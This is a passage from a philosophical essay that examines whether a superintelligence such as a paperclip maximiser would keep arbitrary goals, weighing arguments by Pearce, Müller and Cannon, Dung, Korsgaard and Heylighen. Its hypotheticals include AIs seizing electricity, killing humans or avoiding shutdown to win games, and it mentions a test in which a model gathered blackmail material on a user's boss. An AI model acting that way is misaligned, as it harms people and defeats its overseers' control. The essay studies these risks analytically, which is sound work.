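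One participant in the thread made a different argument, which they called Kantian. They said that Clippy has to be rational to be good at anything, and that being rational requires caring about rationality, and so about objectivity. But paperclips are not objectively special, so an objective Clippy would lose interest in them. An opponent replied that Clippy needs to care about rationality only as a means, by basing its beliefs on evidence. Clippy may well conclude from the evidence that paperclips have no special place in the universe, but it can still want them, because it never wanted them for being special.

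Pearce also needs the premise that an objective agent must be impartial between preferences or experiences, rather than between paperclips. He could most naturally defend it by saying that suffering is bad as a matter of fact, but he wanted his argument to work without objective moral facts. Without them, it's hard to see why impartiality between paperclips is the wrong kind.

Pearce's rule also doesn't always favour people. He conceded that if the thought of too few paperclips caused a superintelligence superhuman anguish, it could rightly put that anguish ahead of "mere human despair". Suppose Clippy's plan would cause 10,000 people 100 units of anguish each, a million in total. Under the rule, a Clippy that would suffer two million units without its paperclips should go ahead. Pearce could add that curing its anguish would be better still, if that were possible. But a very miserable paperclip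 maximiser could pass his test for rationality while doing exactly what the ordinary one does.

### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, start from intelligence rather than impartiality. They examine the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" has a different sense in each, so the two cannot be combined.

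Bostrom explains superintelligence as much more of the intelligence humans have, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal someone else has supplied. If an AI has only instrumental intelligence, it may never become dangerous enough. If it has general intelligence, it could think about its goal and give it up.

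Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a chess computer from an essay by Omohundro. Its makers tell it to play as well as possible, and it works out that it would win more often if it took over the electricity supply or killed everybody. To think of this, it has to consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't then also consider whether chess is worth all this trouble. A human adult playing against a small child can see that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

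Müller and Cannon also imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Believers in the risk accept that it could think that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that one shouldn't stab people because it hurts them. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would have the first three thoughts but not the last two.

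They are right that this line would be arbitrary. But defenders of the thesis don't need it, because what matters is which of Clippy's thoughts determine its actions. Clippy can have all of these thoughts. It should know that stabbing hurts, and it can write an excellent essay on why people shouldn't do it.

In another example, Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks more flexibly, but in the example she never asks whether to win the war. She only drops one instrumental goal for another, and Clippy could excel at that kind of reasoning without questioning its final goal.

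As Dung points out, the orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence might have no motive to change its goal, not that it would be unable to reconsider it. In his own summary of the paper, he gives the example of a footballer who might join the other side if he stopped wanting his team to win.

Müller and Cannon anticipated something like this. They allow that an AI might see what it ought to do and not be moved to do it, but they count this as an extra assumption that needs its own defence, and say that anyone who makes it no longer needs orthogonality. Dung's reading is more natural, because Bostrom's thesis is about what an agent wants. An agent that knows what it ought to do but wants something else is the sort of case Bostrom had in mind.

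The harder objection is that humans do change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung replies that humans may differ from AI here. He also suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This second reply isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers give up food for a cause, and people lose religious faith that they valued for its own sake.

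Müller and Cannon may have given a better answer themselves when they wrote that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. A soldier who comes to doubt a war usually already cares about something besides victory, such as the people the war kills, so he can judge one of his goals by the others. Clippy has only one goal, so it could judge any new goal only by whether it would lead to more paperclips.

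Müller and Cannon also complain that decision theorists have paid little attention to revising utility functions, though some now do. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli model how preferences change and discuss how to choose when one's own might. Such models can describe a Clippy that turns into a philanthropist, but they don't by themselves show that this change is more rational than the reverse.

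### Moral truths and moral motives

A moral realist can offer Clippy a reason to change that doesn't come from its other goals. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written a good deal on AI risk, set out the argument in a 2018 paper. As Dung reports it, it goes like this:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. People can come to know them, so a superintelligence would know them too.
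3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motive to do it.

The third claim is moral internalism. If all three are true, it seems that a superintelligence would want to act morally.

These are respectable views. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, and 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung points out, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

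Many internalists already make an exception for people who aren't thinking rationally, and it might cover Clippy. Others say a stronger motive can outweigh the moral one, so Clippy could be slightly motivated to spare the workers and still make paperclips.

Dung sets these points aside and grants the strong version, because he thinks the argument fails even then. He appeals to amoralists, people who understand morality very well and don't care about it. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and is never tempted to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but says that when she calls lying wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement. Perhaps she only means that lying is what other people call "wrong".

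So strong internalism limits only what counts as a moral judgement, not what anyone can do. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

A realist might reply that Clippy would then lack some moral knowledge, and that a superintelligence shouldn't lack any knowledge. This seems fair, but Clippy could still give every answer a sincere moralist would give and predict what sincere moralists would do. What Clippy lacks might be knowledge, like the quale that Mary lacked, but Clippy would make just as many paperclips without it.

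*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a LessWrong post by a moral realist, argues that a fully rational agent would follow the moral truths because it would be irrational not to. Its example comes from Parfit, and Bostrom had also discussed it. A man cares about his future pain in the usual way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, although he minds agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. It seems obvious that reason should rid him of this indifference. The post concludes that a mind much smarter than any human would likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

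The example is a strong one against Hume, since the man may have no false beliefs. Some Humeans accept that he could be rational, and the American philosopher Sharon Street defended the consistency of such a man in a 2009 paper. But even if he is irrational, he has a stake in the pain he ignores, because every Tuesday he hates what he chose on Monday. This is an important difference from Clippy, which never minds the workers' pain.

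The post also compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine that could take over the world would need to know calculus, so it must be able to discover truths that nobody can see or touch, and these might include moral truths. One commenter answered with Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians took it for granted for about two thousand years before they found consistent geometries without it. Similarly, a mind might build a consistent system of values without assuming that happiness is good. Calculus also differs from morality in that a machine would need to get calculus right, but not morality, to build good factories.

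The post wrongly raises its estimate of the chance that moral realism is true from 85% to 92.5%, on the grounds that if realism is false, nothing matters and people may as well bet on its being true. A bet doesn't make realism any likelier, and it can't help a machine discover moral facts. The post ends up undecided, at close to 50%, and its title claims only that the orthogonality thesis isn't obvious.

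It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that few of the great scientists of the 1930s supported the Nazis. If knowledge and intelligence helped them reject Nazism, they might also help a machine reject bad goals. This is weak evidence. Many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish families, and didn't need unusual insight to oppose Hitler. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported him enthusiastically. All of these scientists had also grown up as humans, with friendships and consciences that could inform their reasoning.

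### Korsgaard on means and ends

So far the Humean has assumed that agents ought at least to choose good means to their ends. Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian philosopher, questioned this in a 1997 paper, *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, arguing that the principle of taking the means to one's ends can't hold on its own.

One of her examples is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses because he has a horror of needles. If a person's end is simply whatever they want most at the time, we can't say that Howard is failing to take the means to his end. His refusal shows that he wants to avoid needles more than he wants to live, and refusing is the perfect means to that. On this view nobody could ever break the instrumental principle, because whatever people did would show what their ends were, and so the principle wouldn't require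 anything of anyone.

Korsgaard concluded that Howard is making a mistake only if he has a reason to live past fifty that doesn't depend on what he feels like today. This requires principles about which ends to adopt, as well as one about means. If she is right, the view that rationality is only about means is unstable.

This is a serious problem for Humeans, but less of one for Clippy. A builder can read Clippy's utility function from its program, so there is a fact about its goal that doesn't depend on what it does on a particular day. If Clippy started building bridges for no reason, the builder could tell that it had broken down. Korsgaard would answer that a thermostat can break down in the same sense, and that this has nothing to do with what Clippy *ought* to do. She may be right, in which case Clippy isn't rational in her sense, but it would still produce paperclips just as efficiently.

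Her conclusion also leaves open which ends a rational agent must adopt. She argued elsewhere that anyone who values anything has to value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's, because being human is what makes them able to value things at all. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher David Enoch raised a difficulty for arguments that derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. Someone can agree that agents must value humanity and still ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is just like an agent but without that commitment. Clippy could presumably lack that commitment and still be very effective at pursuing its goal.

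### Whether intelligence works without human values

All these arguments concern what an agent could be like in principle. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Heylighen (2026) argues that nobody could separate intelligence from values in practice. His argument rests on what AI researchers call the frame problem. An agent in the real world can't examine everything that might be relevant to its plans, because there is far too much of it.

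Chess already shows the scale. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, a program that wanted to examine every game would have to look at

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. The real world is worse still. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, Clippy would have to think about hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then about how to deal with each, and then about how the solutions might interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out the termites and brings in the rust.

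According to Heylighen, animals cope because their values direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has worked out whether the berry is poisonous. Evolution has given each animal many of these shortcuts, and they often conflict, which keeps any one of them from going to extremes. Language models pick up something similar from human writing. A model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would consider machinery and materials, and would never suggest using human flesh.

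This resembles Railton's hypothesis that moral and general learning share a root, but Heylighen goes further in thinking that an agent with a single overriding goal would be overwhelmed. He makes a good case that no real agent could calculate the best possible way to make paperclips, but the same is true of relieving suffering. An agent with either goal would have to take shortcuts, and Yudkowsky's definition of a paperclip maximiser already allows for imperfect calculations.

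The shortcuts don't have to come from human values. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without examining every possible game. They estimate which positions tend to lead to a win and ignore most of the others. The programs use these estimates to pick out what is relevant to a single goal. Heylighen could reply that chess is a small, closed world. But in his account, evolution produced the whole variety of animal values by selecting only for fitness. Selecting for paperclip production might likewise produce an agent with thousands of rough guides to what matters for making paperclips.

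Heylighen's account makes it less likely that an agent would care only about paperclips, as Clippy does. Evolution selected for fitness, but the animals it produced care about sweetness and warmth. Similarly, a process that selected for paperclips might produce an agent that cared about shiny wire and full warehouses, which would make its goals messier than Clippy's but wouldn't make it kinder.

His evidence from language models also supports his view less than it seems to. He expects models to give ethical answers by default, because most of the writing they learn from is ethical. But he accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might dig up incriminating material on the user's boss, and he wants designers to add safeguards against this. A machine that learns from human texts may usually acquire decent values along with intelligence, but Anthropic's blackmail test and Betley's experiment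 with insecure code suggest that people can separate the two to some extent.

Heylighen doesn't share Pearce's view of empathy. He thinks that current language models feel nothing, because they have no living body to protect, but that they can still apply human values well. If he is right, these models are further evidence that an agent can apply such values without feeling.

### The word "rational"

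Some of this dispute is about the word "rational". In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested testing how much of a disagreement is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing what people still disagree about. In the case of Jane and her burger, both sides agree that she knows the cow will die, that the cow's wish to live is far stronger than her wish to eat, and that she gets what she wanted for lunch. Pearce calls this irrational, while his opponents call it selfish. If that is their only difference, their disagreement about Jane is purely verbal.

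On HedWeb, Pearce accepted that "rational" can be defined so that other creatures' preferences don't count, and that most English speakers or economists would probably side with his opponents. But he called the term contested and didn't want to build a bias into its definition. His opponents could reply that he was building in an ethical theory. The primer by crazy88 and a co-author had already distinguished being rational from being right. In 1700, King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own. Most historians think the decision was irrational, but it turned out to be right because a blizzard blinded the Russians and he won. Someone could equally say that Jane's lunch was rational without being right.

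The definition of "rational" matters less than what people try to infer from it. If it includes impartial concern for suffering, then Clippy isn't rational, by definition. But then the fact that superintelligent machines will be very good at planning doesn't show that they will be rational. Someone would have to check separately whether they cared about suffering. Hare's argument has the same limit, since it applies only to someone who is already asking what they ought to do.

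Even after the ban, people still disagree about whether everyone has a reason to prevent agony, whatever they want, and whether an agent that ignored such a reason would be worse at getting what it wanted. Jill's case shows that the answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. Suppose that she is right about how to treat slaves and Jane is wrong. Jill has still given up the comfortable life that both of them wanted, and Jane has kept it. Jill does seem superior to Jane, but not because she is better at getting comfort.

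Pearce's most interesting claim also survives. He imagined a future in which technology lets everyone feel everyone else's experiences directly, and doubted whether two agents who shared all the facts in this way could still want different things. He compared such a conflict to a fist fight between two mirror-touch synaesthetes. This is a claim about what minds would do, so it can't be made true by definition. If the technology existed, people could connect Jane to the cow and see whether she still ordered the burger. They would learn less from connecting Clippy, because it could register the cow's terror in full without having any appetite or conscience for the terror to affect.
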